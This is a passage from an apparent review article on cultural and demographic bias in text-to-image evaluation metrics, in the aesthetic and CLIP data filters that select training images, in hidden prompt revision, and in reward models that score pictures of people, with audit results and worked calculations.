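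| VIEScore | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model UnifiedReward builds on | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Another person | 0.38 | 0.42 |

CLIPScore, HPSv2, VQAScore and TIFA were all clearly worse than the best two metrics at measuring how well an image matches its prompt. TIFA turns a prompt into questions about the picture, so it covers only what the prompt states. UnifiedReward was not trained specifically on culture, but it still did much better than the untrained model.

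Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model on this dataset. They paired images made from the same prompt and measured how often each score was higher for the image people had rated better. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Score | Better image chosen | Correlation with ratings (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
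| CLIPScore | 52.6% | 0.08 |
| PickScore | 68.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 0.41 |
| VQAScore | 76.8% | 0.43 |
| Chang and Chen's model | 83.5% | 0.53 |

CLIPScore was barely better than chance. The other results look better than those in the original study, partly because Chang and Chen removed pairs with similar ratings, about 9% of the total. Their own model also had the advantage of training on pairs from the same collection. The test set contained only about 500 pairs. If it shared prompts with the training set, the model may do worse on new prompts.

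Instructing the model to consider customs such as greetings and dining etiquette seemed to help, since the trained model's accuracy fell to 74.7% without the instruction. However, the researchers removed the instruction only after training, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input.

VIEScore's explanations matched people's views less well than its scores might suggest. Nayak and colleagues selected images for which at least two raters had explained a fault. Four language models then graded how well VIEScore's reasons matched the raters' reasons, from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.19. Giving VIEScore the guidelines written for human raters raised the average to 2.37, and raised the correlation between its scores and people's ratings of how well images matched the prompt from 0.30 to 0.32. The grades came from language models rather than people, but the researchers checked 100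 of them and found them consistent. A developer who uses VIEScore's reasons to decide what to fix may therefore fix the wrong thing, even when VIEScore is right to give the image a low score.

### The limit set by disagreement between raters

The correlations in *CulturalFrames* are low partly because the raters disagreed with each other, so even an ideal score could not correlate perfectly with their ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.32 for ratings of how well the images matched the prompt.

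Treating alpha as the reliability r of a single rater gives a rough estimate of the limit. For the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the average)

With r = 0.32 and three raters, the reliability of the average rating is 0.96/1.64 = 0.59. Its square root, 0.77, is the highest correlation with that average that a score could be expected to reach. The best score reached 0.31, about 40% of this limit. For the overall rating, where alpha was 0.36, the limit is 0.79 and the best score again reached 0.31. Disagreement between raters therefore explains only part of the poor results, and Nayak and colleagues are right that the scores match human judgment badly.

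Their comparison with "another person" makes the scores look better than they are. UnifiedReward's 0.31 is close to the human rater's 0.38, but a score could exceed 0.38 because one person's ratings also reflect that person's quirks. With r = 0.32, we would expect a correlation of 0.32 between two people, and 0.39 between one person and the average of two others. A score that captured exactly what the raters had in common could do much better than either.

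The estimate depends on how the researchers matched scores with ratings. If they used individual ratings instead of averages, the limit would be √0.32 = 0.57, and 0.31 would still be little more than half of it. Alpha also only approximates reliability.

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between groups within a country. On images rated by more than one age group, raters aged 18 to 24 rated the match with the prompt 0.75 on average, compared with 0.68 for those over 45. The formula treats such differences as noise, but a score that perfectly predicted the average rating could still predict older people's ratings poorly.

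### Scores designed for culture

Malakouti and colleagues designed a score for pictures of social activities, such as weddings, dances and meals. They covered 576 activities in 16 countries and calculated the score in four steps:

1. Language models list what such a scene should contain: background, clothing, objects, actions and the arrangement of people. Another step removes errors and duplicates.
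2. A vision-language model describes what the generated image shows.
3. A program compares the two lists. Alignment is the share of expected elements that appear in the image, and hallucination is the share of elements in the image that match nothing on the list of expected ones.
4. Exaggeration measures how much more strongly the image matches a list of stereotypes than real photographs do.

The final score, FAITH, is the average of alignment, 1 − hallucination and 1 − exaggeration. For images generated by Qwen-Image of countries in the Global South, alignment averaged 0.30, hallucination 0.56 and exaggeration 0.10, so FAITH was (0.30 + 0.44 + 0.90)/3 = 0.55, compared with 0.60 for the Global North.

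People from 11 countries rated how well images showed an activity in their country. The rank correlations with their ratings were:

| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | −0.08 |
| VQAScore | 0.14 |
| PickScore | 0.15 |
| InternVL3, asked directly | 0.20 |
| VIEScore, using GPT-4o | 0.35 |
| FAITH, using InternVL3 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.48 |
| Another person | 0.58 |

The written lists raised the correlation for InternVL3, a fairly small open model, by 0.27, more than doubling it, although Malakouti and colleagues call this a 27% improvement. Simply asking GPT-4o the question the human raters had answered worked equally well. GPT-4o did worse as part of VIEScore, so the wording of the question evidently matters.

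FAITH's difference between North and South is harder to trust than its overall correlation. Raters marked 90% of the expected elements as correct, but the lists come from language models, which may cover Italian weddings better than Nepali ones. Some activities also have several correct versions. An Iranian family may eat at a table or around a cloth on the floor, and if the list includes both, no single picture can show everything on it. The real photographs used to measure exaggeration were the five search results per activity with the highest CLIPScores. If CLIPScore gives stereotyped photographs higher scores, this selection makes the generated images look less exaggerated than they are.

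A later paper, *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026), uses a simplified version of FAITH. GPT-4o rates alignment, hallucination and exaggeration from 1 to 5, and the score averages the three after reversing the last two. Because the score depends directly on GPT-4o's judgment, the researchers also asked people from the countries concerned to compare the images.

Another approach is to look up facts before scoring. *CAIRe* (Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues, 2025) uses a multilingual relative of CLIP to match a picture to one of six million entries in a knowledge base. A model then reads the matching Wikipedia article and rates the picture's relevance to a given culture from 1 to 5. On photographs of 68 rare items, such as Portuguese *azulejo* tiles, giving the model the article raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score from 41.0 to 65.5 (100 means finding every relevant culture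 and no others). The researchers had also used Wikipedia to check the correct answers, which gave the method an advantage.

On generated images of common subjects such as breakfasts and weddings, retrieval raised the average correlation with people's ratings only from 0.52 to 0.56. The correlation rose for five countries, including Russia (0.33 to 0.56), and fell for the other five, including Nigeria (0.61 to 0.55). An encoder that does not recognise an object may retrieve the wrong article, so retrieval can bring the encoder's knowledge gaps back into the score. Yayavaram and colleagues also asked about relevance rather than accuracy, and a picture of pyramids behind an Egyptian office may be highly relevant to Egypt and still be a stereotype.

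The three sets of human ratings have different limits because they differ in the number of raters and how well they agreed:

| Study | Raters | Reliability of one rater | Limit | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CulturalFrames*, match with the prompt | 3 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| *Culture in Action* | 2 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| *CAIRe*, generated images | 20 per country | 0.32 (assumed) | 0.95 | 0.56 |

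These are rough estimates, and the raters in each study answered different questions. Part of the apparent progress from 0.32 to 0.56 may come from having more raters or better agreement among them, but even the best score is far below its limit.

*CultureScore* (Rani, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes cultural facts in the questions that a model judge answers about a generated video. A question about whether someone is wearing a kimono, for example, also describes how the front of a kimono overlaps and what its sleeves look like, so the judge needs less cultural knowledge. Another model still has to write these descriptions correctly.

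The best of three video generators met 56.8% of the checks, and none exceeded 52.1% for gestures and other behaviour. LTX-2 had the best scores for visual quality, but people from the countries shown ranked it last. Visual quality and cultural accuracy can therefore diverge, but the test covered only three generators, one of them on a tenth of the prompts, so it doesn't show a general trade-off between the two.

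### Stereotypes added by hidden prompt revision

A low score does not show which part of a system caused the fault. Many commercial image generators use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. Users usually cannot turn this off, and web interfaces do not show them the rewritten prompt.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues examined how DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 revise prompts (*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, 2026). They wrote 280 prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", and adapted them to 31 combinations of language and place. The revised prompts for the United States were closest to those for no particular country. Prompts about Finland gained words such as "snow" and "birch", even when they concerned advertising or politics. Prompts about Egypt gained "pyramid" and "sphinx", and prompts about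 Mexico gained "sombrero" and "cactus". For Swiss and Nordic settings, 77% to 96% of the revised prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive added words.

To test whether the revisions caused stereotyped images, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's revised versions to two open generators that do not rewrite prompts. Another model then described the images. With the revised prompts, "outback" and "kangaroo" became typical of the descriptions for Australia, and "cobblestone" and "pub" of those for Britain. In each generator, 13 to 15 such words became significantly more common, and only one or two became less common. Each generator received both versions of a prompt under the same settings, so its own bias cannot explain the difference.

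India was a partial exception. The open generators added bindis, dhotis and curry even with the original prompts, and the revisions added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The main test also covered only four English-speaking settings and one system's revisions, though a smaller test on Switzerland had a similar result. Across the three commercial systems, an average of 33% to 46% of the words that distinguished a place's pictures already distinguished its revised prompts. Prompt revision therefore explains some of the stereotyping but probably not all of it.

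These results make it harder to compare generators in *CulturalFrames*, where Imagen 3 expanded prompts by default. Its ratings reflect both the added text and how well it drew the scene. Adding text can also help. When Nayak and colleagues added cultural details to 200 of the worst-rated prompts, the average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4, although they did not ask people to rate the new images.

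If a generated image of a Finnish advertising agency is full of snow, a developer should read the revised prompt before retraining the image model. The snow may have come from that prompt, and the model may be able to depict a Finnish office accurately without it.

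## Scores that decide which images enter training data

Scores can also shape a model by determining which images it is trained on. Developers use a pretrained model to score images from the web, then train the next model only on those above a threshold. An image that scores just below the threshold is excluded, even if its caption is accurate.

Two kinds of score are common. An alignment filter uses the cosine similarity between a picture and its caption, usually from CLIP. An aesthetic filter rates the picture alone. LAION used the first kind to build its collections and the second to pick out attractive subsets. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, gives the sizes of these subsets. The last column shows their share of the 2.37 billion images with English captions:

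| Minimum aesthetic score | Images kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The developers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the 5+ subset. Other researchers often use the tiny 6.5+ subset to refine image generators.

### Which captions pass the aesthetic filter

To find out which pictures the CLIP-based LAION-Aesthetics Predictor favours, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined which of the 1.2 billion images in the 4.5+ subset also reached 6.5. They searched the captions for words about identity and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and passing the threshold:

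PMI(word, pass) = log [ P(word and pass) / (P(word) × P(pass)) ]

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pictures pass, which is 1%. The word "garden" appears in 2,000 captions, and 40 of those pictures pass. The fraction is 0.0004 / (0.02 × 0.01) = 2, so pictures with "garden" in the caption pass twice as often as average. With a base-2 logarithm, the PMI is 1. If "garage" also appears in 2,000 captions but only 5 of those pictures pass, the fraction is 0.25 and the PMI is −2. A PMI of zero means that pictures with the word pass at the average rate.

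"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity terms. Captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often than expected by chance. Captions about Hindus, Buddhists and Christians passed more often than those about Jews and Muslims.

PMI does not depend on how common a word is, so the counts matter too. In the 6.5+ subset, 15,706 captions mentioned women, 102 used "gay", 20 "lesbian", 9 "transgender", 2 "bisexual" and none "non-binary". With only nine captions, chance alone could roughly halve or double the measured rate for "transgender". "White" and "Latino" had the same PMI of −0.95, but 9,617 captions in the subset used "white" and 26 used "Latino". Many of the captions with "white" probably describe clothes or walls.

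The predictor does not use the caption, so these differences come from the pictures paired with the words. For example, if "transgender" often appears with posters or screenshots, the low pass rate could arise because the predictor gives lower scores to pictures that contain text. The audit did not separate such causes or measure how skin tone affects the predictor's scores.

Captions that mentioned Asian or African people passed the filter more often than those that mentioned Europeans, which does not fit a simple preference for white people. Taylor and colleagues point out that captions often leave out that someone is white, so searching for "European" may be a poor way to find pictures of Europeans. The word "Asian" can also describe things other than people, such as a meal or an elephant.

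A high pass rate is not necessarily good for a group either. Taylor and colleagues connect the result for women with the "male gaze" in Western art, the depiction of women for the pleasure of male viewers. They worry that more pictures of women in training data could make it easier to generate sexual images of real women, but they did not test this.

### Museum pictures above and below the threshold

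Captions reveal little about artistic traditions, so Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images of works in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5. The table shows some of the departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | Reached 6.5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 | 1.5% |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 | 0.40% |
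| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 | 0.22% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 | 0.20% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 | 0.003% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 | 0% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 | 0% |

No African, Oceanian or Islamic work reached a score of 6.5. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", which judges art by white, Western tastes. But three-dimensional objects score low whatever their origin. The median score for the African, ancient American and Oceanian department is almost the same as for European sculpture and decorative arts, and the Greek and Roman department has the lowest median in the museum. If the 6,191 African, ancient American and Oceanian works scored above 6.5 at the same rate as European sculpture, only 0.2 of them would be expected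 to do so. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that geographic origin affects the score.

Asian art supplied more high-scoring images than any other department, but their range is narrow. The 177 images include 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 55 of them by Hokusai and Hiroshige, who are both known for landscapes. The museum's high-scoring images also include 72 oil paintings and 26 watercolours.

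A test on 81,444 pictures from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art, suggests that realism strongly affects the predictor's scores. Of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted French street scenes, 208 scored 6.5 or higher, compared with one of 762 Picassos and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. Taylor and colleagues say the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty.

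The cause makes little difference to a developer who wants a generator to make convincing images of West African masks. A filter that removes photographs of objects removes much of any tradition that consists mainly of carving, metalwork or ceramics. It would also remove photographs of European sculptures, but European art would still be represented by its paintings.

### Whose ratings trained the predictor

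Taylor and colleagues also traced the predictor's origins through its code, datasets, a blog post and an unlisted video. It learned from three sets of ratings on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Dataset | Images | Raters | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | members of an English-language photo contest site, 2002–2012 | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
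| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

Most images in the second and third datasets had only one rater each. In the second, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings, and the participants were largely Western, educated and rich, according to its documentation.

The ratings also measured different things. Contest members judged how well a photograph fit a theme, such as skyscapes, while the AI enthusiasts judged pictures without a theme. Members disagreed most about unconventional photographs, but LAION trained the predictor on average ratings, which don't show this disagreement.

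Schuhmann, LAION's founder, says more complex versions of the aesthetic predictor predicted the ratings slightly better, but LAION chose the simple one because its rankings looked best "in our subjective view". LAION also asked others to improve the predictor. In *Collaboration Between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky describe a version that hlky retrained on a newer CLIP encoder using the same ratings. They call those ratings limited, and LAION planned to collect more from volunteers. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a new aesthetic model, according to Taylor and colleagues.

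The narrow set of raters is a plausible source of the predictor's biases, especially its higher scores for photographs and realistic scenes. But nobody has retrained it on ratings from other places, such as Lagos or Lima, to see how much its scores would change. CLIP may also contribute, since the predictor can only use information in CLIP's embedding.

### CLIP filtering in DataComp

Alignment filters seem more neutral than aesthetic ones, because they are supposed to remove only captions that do not fit. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, tested this on DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways to select training data. They took 12.8 million image-text pairs and kept those with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.243, which is the top 30%. They then compared pass rates between groups:

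| Pairs | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| All | 30% |
| Caption in English | 48% |
| Caption with "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| One face, labelled male | 28% |
| One face, labelled female | 25% |
| One face, labelled Black and male | 35% |
| One face, labelled Black and female | 29% |

Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words, possibly because these words can be accurate without describing anything visible. A photograph of a transgender politician at a desk may match "a politician at a desk" better than a caption that mentions the politician's identity. The aesthetic audit found a difference in the same direction, although the two filters measure different things.

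Captions with "woman" passed at twice the average rate, but pictures of women passed less often than pictures of men. Both can be true because the captions with "woman" are mostly English and name something visible, while many pictures of women have captions that mention neither the woman nor anything else visible. Labels from Amazon's face-analysis service gave a similar result to the face labels in the table, with 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more after. Pictures of women over 20 passed less often than pictures of men the same age, but pictures of girls and young women passed more often than pictures of boys and young men.

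Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, in which a group that is rare in the raw data becomes even rarer after filtering. Language shows this pattern. English made up 35.5% of the raw captions, and 48% of English captions passed the filter, compared with 30% of all captions. Captions in other languages must therefore have passed about 20% of the time, and the English share rose to about 57%. Websites from non-Western countries also had lower pass rates. Among English captions alone, the gap shrank and some non-Western countries did well, but many still had low rates.

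The pattern does not hold for race. Pictures of people labelled Black passed most often, followed by those labelled Latino, White and Asian, although White people made up 66.8% of the pictures. These labels are uncertain because they came from CLIP itself. The researchers gave each face the label of the most similar portraits in a set of 597 people. This method was right for 90.6% of held-out test portraits overall, but for only 65% of those of Latina women.

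Some differences followed gender stereotypes. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when combined with a word for men than with a word for women, while the reverse was true for "queen" and "girl".

A low pass rate does not prove that the filter made mistakes. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups' pictures may come from websites with worse captions, and they did not check how many of the rejected captions were accurate. The Dollar Street household photographs are clearer evidence of error, because CLIP gave lower scores to photographs of poor homes even when the label was right.

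According to *Filter Like You Test* (2025), DataComp's own best method combined CLIP scores with similarity to the pictures in ImageNet. Selecting for this similarity helps on a benchmark that includes ImageNet, but it also favours pictures that resemble a mostly Western collection.

### From a filter to the next model

Wang and colleagues tested what CLIP filtering does to the next model. They trained three models of the same size on 5 billion pairs each. The first dataset was a random sample of English pairs, the second contained English pairs selected by CLIP, and the third came from a classifier trained to recognise mismatched captions. The table shows accuracy in percent:

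| Test | Random English | CLIP filter | Classifier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 63.0 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Dollar Street, objects | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Dollar Street, location | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| GeoDE, region | 44.2 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |

The CLIP filter improved accuracy on the two standard tests and lowered it on the other four. The largest losses were in recognising where a picture came from. Wang and colleagues conclude that filters can reduce cultural diversity. These results support that conclusion, except that the classifier filter improved recognition of household objects.

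The CLIP filter lowered accuracy on Dollar Street by 0.8 points for the poorest homes and by 3.4 points for the richest, so the income gap shrank. The filter also reduced one kind of gender bias. When a model had to match random images to "male" or "female", the preferred label's lead over an even split fell from 31 points to 14. This lead varied during training but was always smaller than with random English data. Each column describes a single model, so small differences may be chance.

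The next model can then be used as a filter itself. If it was trained on few pictures of a group, it may give that group's correct captions lower scores, leaving even fewer pictures of the group for training the model after it. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) deliberately built this kind of filtering loop. They trained a small CLIP model, used it to select the best-scoring 30% of 11.5 million image-text pairs, trained a new model on the selection, and repeated the process. Average performance on 38 tasks rose from 13.5 to 14.6, 15.4 and 15.6 over four rounds.

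Performance therefore improved even though each model chose the data for the next one. But those tasks mostly test object recognition and retrieval, and the researchers did not track what happened to any group. They warn that a model trained only on its own selection could settle on a biased set of easy examples.

Their remedy is to keep the whole dataset and count the selected pairs twice. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the raw data and passes the filter 20% of the time, while everyone else passes 30% of the time:

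- A strict filter reduces the group's share to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.27) = 6.9%.
- Counting selected pairs twice gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 1.17) = 9.3%.

Mixing did not lower performance. In longer training runs, models scored 17.3 when trained on data selected by OpenAI's CLIP alone, 19.0 on all the data and 19.6 on a mixture of the two. The last two scores are too close to rank with confidence, but neither of those approaches permanently discards pictures.

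### Filters in current models

The filters that shaped today's best-known image generators are hard to identify. Taylor and colleagues note that developers have become cautious about disclosing their data. Stability AI, for example, says only that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was trained on varied data, including synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data".

Technical reports from 2026 show that aesthetic filtering is still common. *BlendFusion* (2026) includes LAION's predictor as an optional filter, together with CLIPScore. *Fine-T2I* (2026) describes a dataset of generated images that had to score above 5.5 on a newer predictor. For *JoyAI-Image* (2026), the developers raised the minimum aesthetic score from 3.0 to 4.6 as training advanced, and later added a vision-language model as a judge.

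Newer methods often replace the small predictor with a general model. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) used a model to rate pictures for composition, lighting and artistic expression. It removed pictures with missing text or a poor match to the prompt, then kept the most attractive 70% of the rest. About 45% of the pictures remained after all three steps.

*WaiT for the Signal* (2026) describes an even simpler method, which uses SigLIP 2 to compare each picture with phrases such as "a professional photograph with great composition". No one has to collect ratings, but the score then depends on which pictures web captions describe as professional or beautiful. A dim phone picture of a kitchen or a blurred picture by a blind photographer would probably score low even with a perfect caption.

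Finding out whose pictures fall below these thresholds requires a count by group, as in the two audits. The thresholds are not comparable across predictors, because a 5.5 on one may be stricter than a 6.5 on another.

Some developers have moved away from strict filters for reasons unrelated to fairness. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) tested and dropped an extra filter for properties such as shape, brightness and naturalness. The filter kept 43.35% of 1.18 billion pictures but made the resulting generator worse, especially at drawing text. *FineVision* (2025) reports that quality ratings from a prompted model also failed as filters for its training data. *WeLM-Image* (2026) trained its own aesthetic model on choices between pairs of pictures and uses the model's continuous score to build datasets with different balances of quality and coverage.

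Another option is to control how much of each subject enters the data. For the original CLIP, OpenAI capped the number of image-text pairs per search term, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes as a way to encourage broad coverage. The cap keeps common subjects from crowding out rare ones that have their own search terms.

Wang and colleagues tried something similar with languages. Seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, together made up 0.8% of their 100 billion pairs, and the researchers raised each language's share to 1%. Average accuracy at matching pictures with captions in these languages rose from 25.0% to 29.9%, while accuracy in the more common languages fell by 0.3 points. The average error on Western tests rose by 0.7 points. These losses are small, but the method needs a reliable label for each pair. Web pages usually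 state their language, but a developer who wanted more pictures of disabled people or poor homes would first need a model that recognises them.

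## Reward models that rate pictures of people

Reward models score the pictures a generator makes, whereas filters select the pictures it learns from. Developers use these scores either to choose the best of several pictures or to steer the generator towards higher-scoring ones. If a reward model scores White doctors slightly higher than Black doctors, both uses will produce more White doctors, even when the prompt doesn't specify race.

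### How three reward models learn from people's choices

PickScore, ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) started as general vision-language models, which their developers then trained to give higher scores to the images people had chosen.

For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app that shows a user two images for a prompt. The user picks one or declares a tie, and the app replaces the rejected image with a new one. PickScore rates an image y for a prompt x as

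s(x, y) = T × (E_text(x) · E_image(y))

where E_text and E_image are CLIP's two encoders and T is CLIP's scaling factor. Training with the Bradley-Terry model then adjusts both encoders to fit the recorded choices. ImageReward, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, introduced, and the second version of HPS, from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, also learn from pairs of images:

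| | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | CLIP | BLIP | CLIP |
| Recorded choices | 583,747 | 136,892 | 798,090 |
| Raters | 4,375 users reached through social media | annotators from a data-labelling company | 57 contractors |
| Task | pick the image you prefer | rate match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank | rank images by preference |

Wu and colleagues write that they chose prompts and images to "eliminate potential bias", but the bias they mean is earlier datasets' heavy use of one image generator and of style words such as "artstation" in prompts. They list the contractors' gender, age and education, but not their country or ethnicity.

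People often disagree about which image is better. ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other on about 65% of pairs. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the researchers' friends and colleagues and 56.8% for random guessing. When two images are about equally good, the choice may depend on something unrelated to quality, such as the looks of the person shown. A reward model that learns such preferences will predict choices better.

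### How a small preference grows

Suppose the scores of images from two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds 0.3 to every image of one group. A generator makes one image from each group, and a program shows the user only the one with the higher score. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the favoured group wins with probability

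Φ(0.3 / √2) = Φ(0.21) = 58%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

The advantage grows with the number of candidates. In one demonstration, ImageReward picked the best of 64 images. If 32 candidates came from each group, with the same offset of 0.3, the winner would come from the favoured group 67% of the time.

Optimisation can go further than choosing from a fixed set of candidates because it changes the image step by step. If changing a person's apparent race raises the score, nothing in the reward prevents it.

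### Optimising pictures of people at work

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this with ReNO, which adjusts the generator's starting noise ε step by step to raise the reward R of the finished image G(ε, p):

new ε = ε + η × ∇[K(ε) + λ × R(G(ε, p), p)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the bracketed expression rises fastest, and η is the step size. K keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, and λ is the weight of the reward.

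The researchers wanted to start from, for example, a Black female doctor and optimise with a prompt that mentions neither race nor gender. Generators rarely produce such an image from a neutral prompt, so they had to search for it:

1. A separate generator made reference images for 120 combinations of four races, two genders and 15 occupations.
2. A search adjusted the noise until the generator being tested made a similar image, first for a prompt such as "photo of a female doctor" and then for "photo of a doctor".
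3. ReNO ran for 100 steps from this noise, using the neutral prompt and one reward model.
4. A method based on CLIP labelled the person's race and gender before and after.

Averaged over three generators, optimising with HPS turned 89.2% of the images labelled Asian, Black or Latino into images labelled White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images labelled White almost always kept that label. More than 39% of the images first labelled female were labelled male after optimisation with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

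Part of this change may come from the starting noise. That noise came from a long search, and K pulls it back towards ordinary noise, from which these generators mostly draw White people. As a check, Abdel Magid and colleagues reversed the objective so that ReNO lowered the reward. People labelled Asian, Black or Latino then kept their race more often, so the reward seems to influence the result. A run with K alone would show how much of the 89.2% is due to the reward. The percentages also depend on the number of steps and on λ, which differed between the reward models.

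In a second experiment, the prompts named the person's gender and sometimes race, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". Optimising with PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. A classifier might flag women more readily than men, so the researchers also measured the proportion of the visible person that was bare skin, which increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

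PickScore's training data is a plausible source of the effect. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who made sexual images and filtered prompts by keyword, but they acknowledge that some of this material remained. Nobody has retrained PickScore without it to see whether the effect disappears.

### Scores for matched pictures

To find out why optimisation changes people in this way, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored three counterfactual image sets. For each reward model, image set and prompt, they fitted the regression

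score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

They first rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the average scores for "a photo of a pilot" were these invented numbers:

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Black | −0.05 | −0.35 |

White men are the baseline, with an average of 0.20 (β₀). The coefficient for being Black is −0.25 and the coefficient for being a woman is −0.15, so the predicted average for Black women is the sum of the three, −0.20. Their actual average is −0.35. The interaction coefficient, β₃, is therefore −0.15, a penalty beyond the separate effects of race and gender.

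On average across the reward models, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the widest gender gaps were about occupations. The gaps tended to follow US employment statistics, with each gender scoring higher in occupations where it makes up most of the workforce. The exceptions favoured men, who also scored higher in many occupations where most workers are women. The gaps were smaller when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces, which are better evidence of a person's occupation than a face is.

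HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". Their rankings therefore don't simply reflect a link between White people and good qualities. VQAScore did show such a link, ranking White people highest for positive words and much lower for negative ones. Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that the general preference for White faces explains why optimisation turns people in the pictures White. That is plausible for HPS and ImageReward, which showed both effects most strongly.

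One weakness is that some of the computer-generated pictures in a set differed in earrings, facial hair or background as well as race and gender.

### Changing only the skin in a photograph

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, avoided such differences by comparing edited versions of the same picture. Xu took 210 real photographs from FairFace and 54 synthetic pictures from the generator SDXL, and made the skin in each lighter or darker in six steps, by up to 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale, without changing the rest of the picture. Four models then scored every version for the prompt "a photo".

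Xu also simulated picking the best of four images and measured how much lighter or darker the chosen skin was than in a random choice. This shift is in degrees on a scale that dermatologists use, where 26 degrees is about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. "None" means that the effect was not statistically significant:

| Score | Penalty for altered skin, synthetic | Penalty, real | Shift in chosen skin tone, synthetic | Shift, real |
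|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | none | 0.074 | 26.1° darker | none |
| PickScore | 0.256 | 0.088 | 5.2° darker | 3.2° darker |
| HPSv2 | 0.0013 | −0.0008 | 14.3° darker | 4.3° lighter |
| ImageReward | none | none | none | none |

On real photographs, the LAION predictor and PickScore scored the original highest and gave lower scores whether the skin was made lighter or darker. Xu made the same change to everything except the skin to test whether skin mattered. The resulting penalty was 0.81 times the penalty for changing the skin for the LAION predictor and 1.22 times for PickScore, and neither ratio differed significantly from 1. These two models therefore seem to react to the photograph being altered rather than to skin tone.

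Xu calls this a "fidelity preference", but the name does not fit all four models. Only the LAION predictor also penalised both shifted colours and blur. PickScore gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores than the originals, and ImageReward did the same for photographs with shifted colours. HPSv2 did not penalise any of the changes to real photographs.

Xu calls HPSv2's response to skin lightness negligible because it is about 90 times smaller than the LAION predictor's. But the two scores are on different scales, and HPS scores usually differ by only hundredths of a point. Selection depends on the order of the scores, not their size, which is how such small differences could shift the chosen skin tone by 4.3 degrees.

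The results for synthetic faces did not carry over to real ones. An auditor using only synthetic pictures would have concluded that the LAION predictor strongly favors darker skin. Xu attributes the mismatch to other differences between SDXL's pictures of people with lighter and darker skin. This explanation is incomplete, because the main analysis compared each edited picture with its own original, so differences between the originals cancel out. The synthetic pictures also covered only three scenes.

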